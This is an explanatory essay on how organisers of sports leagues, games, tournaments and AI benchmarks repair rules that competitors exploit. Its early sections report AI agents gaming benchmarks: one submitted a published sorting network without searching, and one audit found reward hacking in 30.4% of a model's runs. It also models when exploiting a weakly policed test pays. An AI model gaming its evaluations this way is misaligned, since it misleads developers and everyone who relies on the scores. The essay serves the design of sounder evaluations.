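# How evaluation regimes should be revised when competitors exploit them

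## What it means to exploit an evaluation and what its organiser can change

An evaluation regime is the combination of tasks, rules, scoring and enforcement used to compare competitors. Examples include a basketball league, a tournament card game run by its publisher, and a fixed collection of programming tasks (a benchmark) that a research group uses to rank AI models by how many they solve. The organiser writes and revises the rules. The competitor receives the score and may be an athlete, a company or an AI model.

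The intended quality is what the organiser wants the score to reflect. For sport, Wasserman (2013), in *The Economics of the Infield Fly Rule*, uses the legal scholar Mitchell Berman's term "competitive desideratum" for the idea that results should depend, as far as possible, on who is better at the athletic skills that the sport exists to display and reward. The intended quality of an AI test is harder to define. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, a hidden property that evaluators can only infer. If a program solves 80% of a set of mazes and the organiser swaps in smaller ones, its score goes up, although it is no better at mazes.

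An exploit raises a score without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not a written rule forbids it. In the strategy game Civilization 3, cutting down a forest gave the nearest city ten units of production, and players could replant the forest and cut it down again indefinitely. Soren Johnson, a designer on the series, writes in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011) that anyone who wanted to play as well as possible had to keep workers planting and chopping on every tile, which was very dull.

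One AI task concerned sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. The task identified a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) submitted the published network and received full reward, though its record showed no sign that it had searched for one. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such shortcuts inflate scores by subtracting the agent's score without the shortcut from its score with it. Where that comparison was possible, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

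Game designers call an exploit or tactic a degenerate strategy when it is so strong that it crowds out the play the rules were written to produce. Before basketball had a shot clock, for example, teams could protect a lead by holding the ball. Early Civilization games had "infinite city sleaze", which meant building many tiny cities. Each city worked its home tile without needing a citizen, so a city of two citizens worked three tiles, or 1.5 per citizen, while a city of twenty worked 21, or 1.05 per citizen. Fifty tiny cities therefore beat five large ones, and players who knew this found it hard to play any other way, even though managing so many cities was very tedious.

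### Cheating, loopholes and strong play

People often use "exploit", "cheat" and "gaming the system" interchangeably. *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's textbook *Rules of Play*, distinguishes players by their attitude to the rules. A cheat secretly breaks the written rules to win. An unsportsmanlike player obeys the written rules but uses them against the spirit of the game. A dedicated player studies the rules harder than everyone else and finds better ways to win within them.

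A rule's wording can defeat its purpose, as it did in an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. The rules prohibited base runners from interfering with fielders. Louisville's Reddy Mack had just scored, so he was no longer a base runner, and he blocked the Brooklyn catcher while a teammate ran home. The umpire called the teammate out, although no written rule supported the call, and a rule change later closed the gap. *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers disagree about what could justify that call. Formalists hold that a sport consists only of its written rules, so the umpire had no basis for his decision. Broad internalists hold that the rules serve underlying principles. On their view, baseball exists to test running, batting, throwing and catching, so an umpire may stop players from wrestling instead.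 Their critics reply that such principles are too vague to guide decisions.

The critics have a point when the purpose is open to dispute. Some Pac-Man players memorised patterns of movement instead of improvising. Others thought this violated the spirit of the game, while the pattern players thought they had found a better and more demanding way to play. The rules don't settle who was right. *Entering the "Grey Zone" of Sports Jurisprudence* (Rodenberg, 2022) uses "grey zone" to mean the area where fair tactics meet unfair manipulation.

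Organisers of AI tests define exploitation differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when an agent takes an action whose purpose is plain from the commands themselves, such as editing the program that collects the measurements. It lets agents reuse public methods and code, and it records ambiguous cases separately. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass a violation only if they find a concrete mechanism, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a link to the grade. If an agent passes without properly solving the task but the evidence falls short of this, they call the pass unearned. The fault may then lie with the verifier, the program or person that decides whether an attempt passes.

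Shao and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary searching, caching or file access can comply with the rules and still make a score meaningless. That seems right, and it explains why the sorting network counts as an exploit even if the agent broke no rule. An organiser needs evidence about rules and intent to punish a competitor, but can repair the test knowing only that the score rose without an improvement in quality.

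### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general tendency behind this is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

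Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which the collapse can happen:

- Regressional: whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it, as a team would by drafting basketball players on height alone, to take an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: strong selection moves competitors into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
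- Causal: the organiser pushes on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that does not carry through to the goal, as a teacher would by simply raising everyone's grades.
- Adversarial: an agent whose goals differ from the organiser's brings the collapse about.

Most exploits are adversarial, but the other variants matter because they call for different repairs. In the simplest regressional model, the measure M equals the goal G (here, quality) plus random error. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a competitor who scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in quality. A more accurate measure would help, but a ban would not, because nobody has cheated. The causal variant can also arise without bad intent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative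 answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further neither helps nor harms the goal, and strong when doing so harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, and that harm is more likely when the distribution of gaps is long-tailed.

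### When a tactic deserves its own rule

Goodhart's law does not help an organiser decide which tactics to act against. Wasserman, a law professor, offers a test for sport based on baseball's infield fly rule. Normally, when a fielder catches a ball in the air, the batter is out and the runners have to hold their bases. If the fielder lets an easy pop-up drop on purpose, the runners must run, and quick throws can often put two of them out. In an 1893 game, John Montgomery Ward of the New York Giants let one drop to get a fast runner out and leave a slow one on base. Rulemakers responded with a rule that winter and amended it in 1895, 1901 and 1904. Today, if there are fewer than two outs and runners on first and second or on all three bases, the umpire calls the batter out on an easy infield pop-up whether or not anyone catches it.

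Wasserman calls this a limiting rule, meaning a rule for one particular situation that overrides the ordinary ones. He thinks such a rule is justified only under four conditions:

1. The play gives one side large benefits at almost no cost, and the other side large costs with almost no benefit.
2. The favoured side controls the play, and the other side has no means of countering it.
3. The imbalance arises because the favoured side deliberately declines to do what the game ordinarily expects.
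4. The advantage is large enough to tempt a side whenever the situation comes up.

His later essay, *Football and the Infield Fly Rule*, applies the conditions to the 2012 Super Bowl. The New York Giants led by four points with 17 seconds left, and New England, far from the end zone, needed a touchdown. The Giants had twelve men on the field for the next play instead of eleven. The pass failed, and the officials penalised the Giants five yards, but New England did not get back the eight seconds the play had used. The extra man seems to have been an accident, though a former coach had designed a play that put up to three extra defenders on the field for just this situation.

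Used deliberately, the tactic meets all four conditions. The five-yard penalty barely hurts the defence, while the offence loses nearly half its remaining time. The offence can only run its play against too many opponents. Teams ordinarily try to avoid penalties, but here the defence wants one. Any team protecting a similar lead would have the same reason to try it. From the 2012 season the league had officials stop such a play before it began, so the defence lost five yards without running down the clock. The new penalty also applies to honest mistakes, which Wasserman accepts because no good football depends on having twelve defenders.

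A year later Baltimore, leading by four with eleven seconds left, had its punter run around his own end zone for eight seconds and then step out of bounds, giving away two points. The tactic looked just as strange, but it didn't meet the second condition. San Francisco could have tackled the punter sooner and could still have won from the kick that followed, so Wasserman would leave the tactic alone.

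The test works less well outside head-to-head games. When an AI agent exploits a benchmark, it harms rival developers and anyone who relies on the ranking, and they cannot respond during the evaluation. The second condition is therefore met almost automatically. The test then depends more on the third condition, and so on a clear account of what the organiser expected competitors to do.

### Whether an exploit pays

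A limiting rule imposes the result that ordinary play would have produced, which may not be enough to deter anyone. Before the last kick of that same game, Baltimore's quarterback, Joe Flacco, talked on the sideline about running onto the field to tackle the returner if he broke free. The rules allow but do not require officials to award the touchdown in such a case. Flacco reasoned that the worst outcome was a touchdown that would have happened anyway.

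A small model captures this reasoning. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and that success scores 1. An exploit also scores 1 unless the organiser catches it, which happens with probability d and costs the competitor L. Exploiting pays when

(1 − d) − dL > h.

Let h be 0.3 and d be 0.5. If the organiser only cancels the exploits it catches, L is 0 and the expected value of exploiting is 0.5, which is higher than the 0.3 from honesty. A penalty lowers the value of exploiting to 0.5 − 0.5L, so honesty is the better choice when L is above 0.4. In general, L has to exceed (1 − d − h)/d. With h still at 0.3, an organiser who catches only one exploit in ten would need a penalty of more than six times the value of a success, and one who imposes no penalty would have to catch more than 70% of exploits. The temptation to exploit is greatest on hard tasks. If h falls to 0.05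 while d stays at 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.9.

The board game Illuminati has an optional set of rules that sets L to zero because the publisher wanted people to cheat. Players may steal from the bank or misread the dice, and *Breaking the Rules* recounts that anyone caught must undo that cheat but suffers no other penalty. An organiser of an AI benchmark who only voids the offending run has adopted the same rule, presumably without wanting to encourage cheating.

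The organiser may also penalise honest attempts by mistake. If this happens with probability f, an honest attempt is worth (1 − f)h − fL. With f at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the penalty needed rises from 0.4 to about 0.58, and the organiser sometimes imposes it on honest competitors. Such errors are likely wherever judges have to interpret behaviour. When two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently labelled 39 passing attempts, they disagreed about whether five of the passes were legitimate.

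The model also assumes that a competitor weighs the risk of a penalty and is worse off when it is imposed. An AI model loses nothing when an organiser voids its benchmark run, so a penalty has to fall on its developer or lower the reward the AI model receives in training.

### What the organiser can change

An organiser who finds an exploit has six broad options, and often combines them.

- Remove the gain. If the exploit earns no more than honest play would, it never pays, whatever the values of d and L. Civilization 4 charged upkeep for each city, on a scale that rose with the total number, and this ended infinite city sleaze.
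- Forbid and punish. This raises L, and it works only if the organiser can also catch offenders. In 2013 the National Football League fined a head coach $100,000 after he appeared to step onto the field in a runner's path. Card-game publishers can ban the offending card itself.
- Narrow what competitors can reach. The organiser of an AI test can cut off the network or remove files that contain answers. Luo and colleagues make the smallest change that blocks the known route and then run fresh attempts, because agents may reach the same information another way. If no honest attempt passes afterwards, they do not treat the task as ready for reuse.
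- Change what is published. An organiser can hold back test items or details of the scoring. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of OpenAI's o3 that found reward hacking, meaning passing scores by unintended routes, in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, and suggested that a visible scoring function might explain part of the gap. Publishing more can help too: *OWE-Bench* released a list of every deliberate exploit attempt that its audit found.
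- Replace the test. Some AI benchmarks, such as LiveBench, refresh their tasks over time. The organiser loses some comparability with older scores.
- Leave it alone. In the strategy game Command and Conquer, players began to win early with a "tank rush", which spoiled many games until others worked out defences, and the game ended up with more strategies than before. Fixes can also annoy the people they are for. Civilization 3 stopped players from reloading a saved game to get a luckier battle, and, as the Game Developer column records, some of them accused the game of cheating. The designers made the fix optional.

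## Basketball's shot clock and the end of stalling

Before 1954 the National Basketball Association (NBA) did not limit how long a team could keep the ball without shooting. Holding the ball, or stalling, was the safest play for a team that was ahead, because its opponents could not catch up without the ball and a missed shot often gave it to them. In the 1953–54 season teams made only 37.2% of their shots from open play, according to Basketball-Reference's *Division Standings* for that year.

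The trailing team responded mainly by fouling. A foul stopped play and usually gave the other side one free throw, an unguarded shot worth one point, after which the fouling team had a good chance of getting the ball. Teams made 70.9% of their free throws that season, so a team that fouled gave up about 0.71 points on average. A shot from open play, worth two points, averaged about 0.74. The exchange was roughly even, which was much better for the trailing team than letting the leaders run out the clock. The leaders could then foul in turn, to hold their opponents to one point instead of two. Dolph Schayes, who played for the Syracuse Nationals, described the result in Deseret News' *Shot clock invention celebrated* as "a march from one foul line to the other". A 1953 playoff game between Boston and Syracuse went to four overtimes and had 107 fouls, and Boston's Bob Cousy scored 30 of his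 50 points from free throws.

### The 19–18 game

The most notorious stall took place on 22 November 1950, when the Fort Wayne Pistons visited the Minneapolis Lakers. Bored Historian's *Historical Pro Basketball 1954-56*, a fan's account based on printed histories, describes the game quarter by quarter. The Lakers had won 29 home games in a row, and their small court suited their large, slow players. Fort Wayne's coach, Murray Mendenhall, also believed they were using an illegal zone defence, in which players guard areas of the court instead of individual opponents. He had his team pass the ball back and forth near midcourt to draw the Lakers out, but they stayed under their basket.

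Minneapolis led 13–11 at half-time and 17–16 after three quarters. In the first eight minutes of the last quarter, each team scored one free throw. Fort Wayne, a point behind, then held the ball for almost four minutes until Larry Foust scored with ten seconds left. Fort Wayne won 19–18 as spectators threw debris and demanded their money back.

The Pistons did not lead for most of that game, but stalling could still help them because they were the weaker team, and a weaker team is more likely to win when there are fewer chances to score. Suppose the better team wins 55% of exchanges, each worth one point. It finishes ahead about 83% of the time over 91 exchanges, but only about 65% of the time over 15.

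Fort Wayne had broken no rule. Maurice Podoloff, the league's president, told the owners he did not want to see another game like it. Less than seven weeks later, Indianapolis and Rochester played six overtimes, and in each one the team that won the opening tip held the ball for a last shot.

### Rules that coaches learned to beat

The league tried many smaller fixes. Gross (1955), in *What’s Wrong with Big-Time Basketball*, a scathing magazine article, counts some 14 major rules since 1949 that coaches had "toyed with". Several dealt with fouling:

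- After a foul late in the game, players of similar height contested a jump ball, in which the referee throws the ball up between two opponents.
- A team that fouled deliberately, or fouled an opponent in the opponent's own half, gave away two free throws instead of one.
- When an opponent fouled for the third time in the third or fourth quarter, the other team got possession.

The possession rule worked well in a one-night trial at Madison Square Garden in 1952, when the referees called only 23 fouls. But Podoloff had visited both dressing rooms beforehand and asked everyone to behave, and the referee Phil Fox told reporters afterwards, "The coaches are thinking already how to beat it." A week later, New York and Boston took 67 minutes to play the last 14 minutes of a game, and 38 of the 56 points scored in that stretch came from free throws. The coaches had decided that giving up one free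 throw for a chance at two points was still worthwhile. The rule stayed in force for a full season because Podoloff could not get the owners and coaches to agree to drop it.

In 1952–53 the league also adopted an "honor system". Coaches promised not to order deliberate fouls, and owners took responsibility for their coaches. Nobody faced a penalty for breaking the promise (L was zero in the payoff model from the previous section), and the fouling continued.

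These rules made stalling safer because they increased the penalty for fouls, which trailing teams committed mostly in response to stalling. As long as the leading team could hold the ball until the end, the trailing team had to foul, almost regardless of the penalty. Another change doubled the width of the lane in front of the basket from six feet to twelve, which reduced crowding there but gave a leading team no new reason to shoot.

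### Where the 24 seconds came from

Danny Biasone, who owned the Syracuse Nationals, wanted to limit the time a team could hold the ball. Howard Hobson, a college coach, had already suggested a clock, and Biasone worked out his version with Leo Ferris, the Nationals' general manager. Inquirer Bandera's *The 24-second shot clock* gives Biasone's own explanation. He looked at the box scores of games he had enjoyed, in which nobody stalled, and noticed that each team took about 60 shots. A game lasts 48 minutes, so:

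48 × 60 = 2,880 seconds, and 2,880 ÷ (2 × 60) = 24 seconds per shot.

Sixty shots a game was well below the 1953–54 average of 75.4 per team, which works out at one shot by either side every 19 seconds. Biasone's 24-second limit allowed more time than that, so it left most ordinary play alone and mainly affected teams that were holding the ball. 99% Invisible's *Game Changer* instead explains the 60 shots as the number a team needed to score 80 points. But at the accuracy of 1953–54, 60 shots and an average number of free throws would have produced about 68 points.

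In August 1954 Biasone and Ferris staged a practice game with a 24-second limit at a Syracuse high school. League officials came to watch, along with the coaches Red Auerbach and Clair Bee. Schayes, who played, told Mennel in *Buzzer Beater* that the players felt they had almost no time and kept shouting at each other to shoot, but the owners loved it.

The scrimmage may not have decided the matter. Nothing But Nylon, a basketball website, dates the league's adoption of the clock to 22 April, four months before it. According to Sports Illustrated's *Pro Basketball Floundered Until It Brought in Feisty Maurice Podoloff* (1986), Biasone proposed the rule at the owners' annual meeting, and Podoloff approved it for exhibition games before making it mandatory for the 1954–55 season. A single practice game could show whether players were able to get a shot off in time, but not how coaches would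 respond once they had a season to work on the rule, as the night at Madison Square Garden had already shown. Gross expected coaches to find a way round this rule too.

### The measured effect

Scoring and shooting both rose at once, and went on rising in the second season. These are averages per team per game:

| Season | Points | Shots from open play | Shots made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 (no clock) | 79.5 | 75.4 | 37.2% |
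| 1954–55 | 93.1 | 86.4 | 38.5% |
| 1955–56 | 99.0 | 91.4 | 38.7% |

The figures for the first clock season come from Inquirer Bandera, and the scoring average matches Basketball-Reference's records for the eight teams. The average rose by 13.6 points that season, of which about eight came from taking more shots, two from better accuracy and three from free throws. If teams in 1953–54 played at the new pace whenever they weren't stalling, the difference in shots implies about six minutes of stalling per game, though nobody measured it directly.

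The shot clock had less effect on fouling. Teams averaged 25.4 fouls per game in 1953–54 and 26.4 in 1955–56, according to Basketball-Reference, although Golden Basketball Magazine's *NBA Finals* claims that they committed far fewer after the change. Because the game was faster, fouls per 100 possessions still fell, from about 28 to 24.

This evidence compares one league before and after the clock, which was not the only change. In 1954–55 the NBA also limited teams to six fouls per quarter, with an extra free throw for the opponent after each further foul. Sports Illustrated's *Halfway Point in Pro Basketball* (1955) credits this rule, alongside the clock, with making deliberate fouls unattractive. On its own, the foul limit might have helped teams that stalled, as the earlier penalties had. Together, the two rules ended stalling and removed much of the reason to foul in response. The foul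 limit probably explains some of the additional free throws, but it is less likely to explain the 11 additional shots per team, since teams were not committing many fewer fouls.

Other changes matter less for the statistics. George Mikan, the Lakers' dominant centre, retired before the season, and the Los Angeles Times' *1954-55 Season* notes that many people thought the new rules were aimed at him. Baltimore's team folded in November, but leaving it out of the previous season's average raises that average only from 79.5 points to 79.7. In the league's first season, 1946–47, teams had averaged between 83 and 103 shots a game, according to StatMuse's *NBA team stats by year*, so the clock brought shooting back to roughly its earlier level. The increase therefore looks more like the end of a slowdown than a new style of play, although early teams also missed far more of their shots.

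### Whether the clock saved the league

Podoloff called the clock the "salvation of professional basketball", and Schayes said much the same. Ned Irish, who ran the New York team, said in January 1955 that the league could not have survived another season like the last one. All three had a stake in the league, and none of them could know what would have happened without the clock.

The evidence on attendance is thin. Snopes' *The Origins of Basketball's 24-Second Shot Clock* (2006) quotes Podoloff as saying in December 1955 that receipts were up 57% so far that year, and puts the rise in attendance at 50% over two years. Mennel gives a rise of 40% over a vaguer period. Midway through the first season with the shot clock, Sports Illustrated reported only that attendance was "beginning to creep up".

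Boston's attendance figures fit a slow start. The team drew 156,912 people in 1953–54, an average of 7,469 per home game. Stats Crew's *1954-55 Boston Celtics Statistics* gives a total of 175,675 for the next season, but there were more home dates, so the average fell to 7,027. By 1955–56 the total was 209,645, a third higher than before the clock. In Syracuse, only 2,052 people saw the Nationals beat Boston 120–107 in December 1954, while more than 5,000 watched a college game in the same building two days later.

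Television is a competing explanation. Sports Illustrated's *This Vintage Year* (1957) names NBC's Saturday broadcasts as the chief reason so many cities wanted a team. The broadcasts were then in their fourth season, so they began in the same season as the clock. The two causes are hard to separate because, according to the magazine, viewers liked the fast play without stalling. There is strong evidence that the clock changed the game. The clock may well have helped the league's finances too, but the claim that it rescued the league remains unproven.

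### Why nobody had to judge stalling

A ban on stalling would have required referees to distinguish it from patience. Mendenhall could have said that his players were waiting for the Lakers to abandon an illegal defence, and he might have been telling the truth. With a shot clock, the official only needs to know whether the team shot in time. At first, someone often stood at the side of the court with a stopwatch and shouted "Time!", but by the end of the season every team had installed visible clocks.

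The penalty also fits the tactic, because a team that runs out of time loses the ball, which is what a stalling team is trying to keep. Teams may still use up 23 seconds for any reason, but they then have to shoot and risk giving the ball away. The rule applies equally to a leader protecting its advantage and to an underdog trying to shorten the game.

The shot clock limited stalling but did not end it. In the deciding game of the 1955 finals, Fort Wayne led Syracuse by 17 points in the second quarter. Biasone said afterwards that under the old rules the Pistons would have stalled and a flurry of fouls would have followed. Instead, Syracuse caught up, and stalling and fouling returned for only a few seconds at the end. With the score tied 91–91 and 18 seconds left, Syracuse got the ball and held it for a last shot until Fort Wayne fouled George King six seconds later. King made one of two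 free throws, and Syracuse won the title 92–91.

A time limit also restricts teams that have honest reasons to play slowly. Gross complained in a newspaper column that ball-handling had become a liability. The first season only weakly supports that worry. Fort Wayne played slowly and waited for good shots, yet tied Syracuse for the best record in the league. The two finalists each scored less than the league average and had the league's two best defences.

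### College basketball without a clock

Men's college basketball had no national shot clock for another three decades, and stalling continued. In 1973 Tennessee beat Temple 11–6. Some teams used the four corners, in which four players spread out towards the corners of the attacking half while a fifth dribbled in the middle. Opponents of a clock feared that small colleges could not keep up with the strongest teams in a running game. Stalling helped weaker teams, as it had helped Fort Wayne in 1950, but in college basketball people defended it as a way to keep games close.

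Several conferences experimented with clocks before the National Collegiate Athletic Association introduced a 45-second limit for men in 1985–86. It shortened the limit to 35 seconds in 1993–94 and to 30 in 2015–16. Women's college basketball had officially adopted a 30-second clock in 1970–71. The college experience suggests that stalling would not have disappeared on its own, although the comparison with the NBA is not a controlled one because players, schedules and game lengths differ. In United States high schools, state associations still decide whether to use a clock. Where there is no clock, referees often penalise excessive stalling as a foul or unsportsmanlike conduct, and they must decide for themselves how much is excessive.

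## Badminton at the 2012 Olympics and formats that reward losing

Some competitions give a team or player a reason to tank, or lose on purpose. Stalling, by contrast, helped a basketball team win the game it was playing. The best-known case of tanking comes from the women's doubles badminton at the London Olympics on 31 July 2012, the last day of the group stage.

Sixteen pairs played in four groups of four. Each pair met the other three in its group, and the top two went through to the quarter-finals. The organisers had fixed the knockout bracket in advance:

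- Top half: winner of Group A against runner-up of Group C, and winner of B against runner-up of D.
- Bottom half: winner of C against runner-up of A, and winner of D against runner-up of B.

Two pairs in opposite halves could meet only in the final. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, give the Group A table before its last match:

| Pair | Played | Won | Lost | Sets won | Sets lost |
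|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Russia | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

### Why losing made sense

China's Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, the top seeds, had one match left, against Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea. Both pairs had already qualified, so the match would decide only which of them finished first.

Another Chinese pair, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei, were seeded second. They had lost to a Danish pair that morning and finished second in Group D, which put them in the top half of the bracket. If Wang and Yu won Group A, they would also be in the top half and could meet Tian and Zhao in the semi-final. If Wang and Yu finished second, the two Chinese pairs could not meet before the final.

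Suppose, for illustration, that the two Chinese pairs are equally good and that each beats any other opponent 80% of the time. If Wang and Yu won the group, they would have a 45% chance of reaching the final and a 36% chance of gold. If they finished second, those chances would rise to 64% and 39%. Their chance of gold would rise because Tian and Zhao would have to win one more match before the two pairs could meet, and might lose it. China's chance of winning both gold and silver would rise from zero to 41%.

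Finishing second meant a harder quarter-final, against the winner of Group C instead of the runner-up. In this model, losing still improves Wang and Yu's chance of gold if they would win that quarter-final more than 74% of the time, and their chance of reaching the final if they would win it more than 56% of the time. The case for losing was therefore much stronger for a pair that valued a silver medal, or for a coach who wanted two medals, than for a pair that cared only about gold.

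Both pairs in the Group A match served into the net and hit routine shots long. No rally in the first game lasted more than four shots, and the crowd reacted angrily. South Korea won 21–14, 21–11.

That result gave the pairs in Group C a reason to lose as well. The winner of Group C would now face Wang and Yu in the quarter-final, and the runner-up would face Jung and Kim. About an hour later, Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung of South Korea played Meiliana Jauhari and Greysia Polii of Indonesia. Both pairs had already qualified, and both appeared to be trying to lose. South Korea's head coach, Sung Han-kook, said his pairs had copied the Chinese tactic.

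### Whose fault it was

The referee, Torsten Berg, showed a black card, which meant disqualification, during the Group C match but withdrew it when the coaches protested. The next day the Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and for conduct harmful to the sport.

The other pairs from the same groups replaced the disqualified pairs. Canada's Alexandra Bruce and Michelle Li, who had lost all three group matches without winning a set, reached the semi-finals and finished fourth. Tian and Zhao won gold. The disqualifications enforced the rule but made the rest of the tournament a poorer test of which pair was best.

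The players' defenders said the players had been doing their best to win the tournament, and that athletes in many sports save energy in early rounds. The federation's technical delegate, Paisan Rangsikitpho, apologised to the public and said the play was not in a good spirit. Kendall and Lenten observe that athletes may think it is up to administrators to set the right incentives.

Both sides have a case. Unlike Fort Wayne in 1950, the players broke a written rule. But the organisers had created a format in which a pair could miss out on a medal by following that rule.

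The rule is also hard to enforce, because officials have to judge effort. That was easy with the four pairs because they played so badly. The case of Australia's basketball team at the 2014 World Cup was less clear. Australia rested key players in its last group match and lost 91–83 to Angola after leading 42–29 at half-time. The defeat left it third in its group, so it could not meet the United States until the semi-finals. It lost its next match to Turkey by a point, and investigators later cleared it of tanking.

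### Timing, draws and the federation's repair

Some tournaments start a group's last matches at the same time so that nobody can adjust to the other result. Kendall and Lenten point out that this would have made no difference in London, because China and South Korea had already qualified regardless of the result between Russia and Canada.

Starting the last matches of all four groups together might have helped, though it would have meant playing eight matches at once. Wang and Yu would not have known that Tian and Zhao, the second seeds, would finish second in Group D. They would probably have expected Tian and Zhao to win that group and land in the bottom half, which would have given them a reason to win Group A. But their coaches could still have followed the other scores during play.

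Kendall and Lenten suggest drawing the quarter-finals after the group stage, so that nobody knows in advance which opponents each finishing position will bring. How well this works depends on the rules of the draw. If any qualifier can meet any other, neither first nor second place brings an advantage. If group winners can only draw runners-up, winning the group usually brings an easier quarter-final, but a winner may still draw a strong pair that finished second.

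The federation chose a partial draw for the 2016 Games. Group winners kept fixed places in the bracket, and a new draw decided which of them each runner-up would face. In the 2012 situation, this format would have weakened the incentive to lose but not removed it. Assuming a random draw in which no runner-up could face the winner of its own group, and an otherwise unchanged bracket, Wang and Yu would have had a 67% chance of being in the same half as Tian and Zhao by winning Group A, and a 22% chance by finishing second. Under the old format, the chances were 100% and zero.

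No similar disqualifications followed at the Olympics held in 2016, 2021 and 2024. The new draw may be part of the reason, but the 2012 disqualifications may also have deterred players, and officials would find it hard to detect a pair that disguised a deliberate loss better.

### What theorists have proved

The London matches prompted *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (Pauly, 2014), a mathematical study of tournaments where everyone in a group plays everyone else and the top two advance. Pauly proves that, under several reasonable constraints, no such format can rule out situations where a team gains by losing.

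An organiser can prevent this kind of manipulation by letting fewer teams through. In a more general model, Vong (2017) proved that a multi-stage tournament is safe from it if and only if just the top-ranked player qualifies from each group, according to *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017). If second place means elimination, nobody can use it to get an easier opponent. But a single upset can then eliminate a strong team, as it would have eliminated Tian and Zhao, who won gold in London.

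The players in Vong's model lose to get an easier opponent, so they gain only on average and might still lose the next match. Dagaev and Sonin (2018) studied cases in which a team is certain to gain by losing. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) explains that they considered systems that combine several leagues and knockout cups, where a team that earns the same prize twice receives it only once. Dagaev and Sonin proved that such systems usually give some team a risk-free reason to lose.

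The trouble comes from the rule for filling the spare place. For example, European qualifying for the 2022 football World Cup reserved two play-off places for teams that had done well in the earlier Nations League but finished outside the top two in their qualifying group. Suppose that team X can no longer reach the top two and is next in line for one of these places, just behind team Y. The two meet in the last match, and Y needs a win to finish second. If X loses, Y goes through from the group and X gets the reserved place, but if X wins, Y takes that place and X is out.

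These theorems show that a reason to lose can arise, but not how often it will. Organisers who cannot remove the problem can still make it rarer. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) estimates how likely it is in those World Cup qualifiers and finds that restricting which teams can share a group makes the competition significantly fairer. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (2022) measures the temptation to lose at the World Cup itself and proposes a policy that substantially reduces it.

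### Forty years of the NBA draft lottery

The NBA rewards losing deliberately, whereas the badminton format did so by accident. Each year NBA teams take turns choosing the best new players in a draft, and the league gives weak teams a better chance of choosing early to help them catch up. One star can transform a basketball team, so a team with no hope of winning the title may prefer to lose.

*A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy* proves that this conflict is unavoidable for any lottery that depends only on the final standings. Unless such a lottery treats all teams outside the playoffs equally, some team will have an incentive to lose. But equal treatment gives the weakest teams no extra help, and it still gives a team near the cut-off a reason to miss the playoffs.

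The league has moved back and forth between these two problems. CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* describes each version:

| Drafts | Chance of the first pick | Picks decided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | 50% for the worst team in each conference | First two |
| 1985–86 | Equal for the seven teams outside the playoffs | All seven |
| 1987–89 | Equal for all teams outside the playoffs | First three |
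| 1990–93 | 16.7% for the worst team, falling to 1.5% | First three |
| 1994–2018 | 25% for the worst team, falling to 0.5% | First three |
| 2019–26 | 14% for each of the worst three, falling to 0.5% | First four |
| 2027–29 | 5.4% for each of the worst three, 8.1% for the next seven, 5.4% or 2.7% for six others | All sixteen |

The NBA introduced its draft lottery after suspicions that the Houston Rockets had lost on purpose in 1983–84, when they lost 17 of their last 22 games. In one of those games, Elvin Hayes, aged 38, played all 53 minutes, although he averaged less than 13 that season. The first lottery gave every team that missed the playoffs the same chance at the first pick, which removed the reason to finish last. But Bob Ferry, Washington's general manager, immediately warned that some teams "might prefer not making the playoffs".

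Fairness then became the bigger concern. After the worst team fell to the fifth pick, the league limited the lottery to the first three picks in 1987, and in 1990 it began giving weaker teams better odds. In 1993 Orlando won the first pick for the second year running, despite having won half its games and holding only one of the 66 lottery balls. In response, the league raised the worst team's chance of winning the first pick to 25%.

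In *Losing to win* (2002), Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon used the early changes as a natural experiment. In 1984–85, when the lottery odds were equal, teams that could no longer reach the playoffs did not lose more often than others. In 1989–90, the first season with weighted odds, eliminated teams were 19% less likely to win. This is good evidence that teams respond to the lottery, although it covers only a few seasons.

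### Flattening the odds in 2019

From 2013 the Philadelphia 76ers planned to lose for several years, trading away established players to collect draft picks. A proposal to reform the NBA's draft lottery failed in 2014 because only 17 of the 30 owners supported it and it needed 23. In 2017 the owners passed a milder version, which gave the three worst teams equal odds of the first pick from the 2019 draft onwards.

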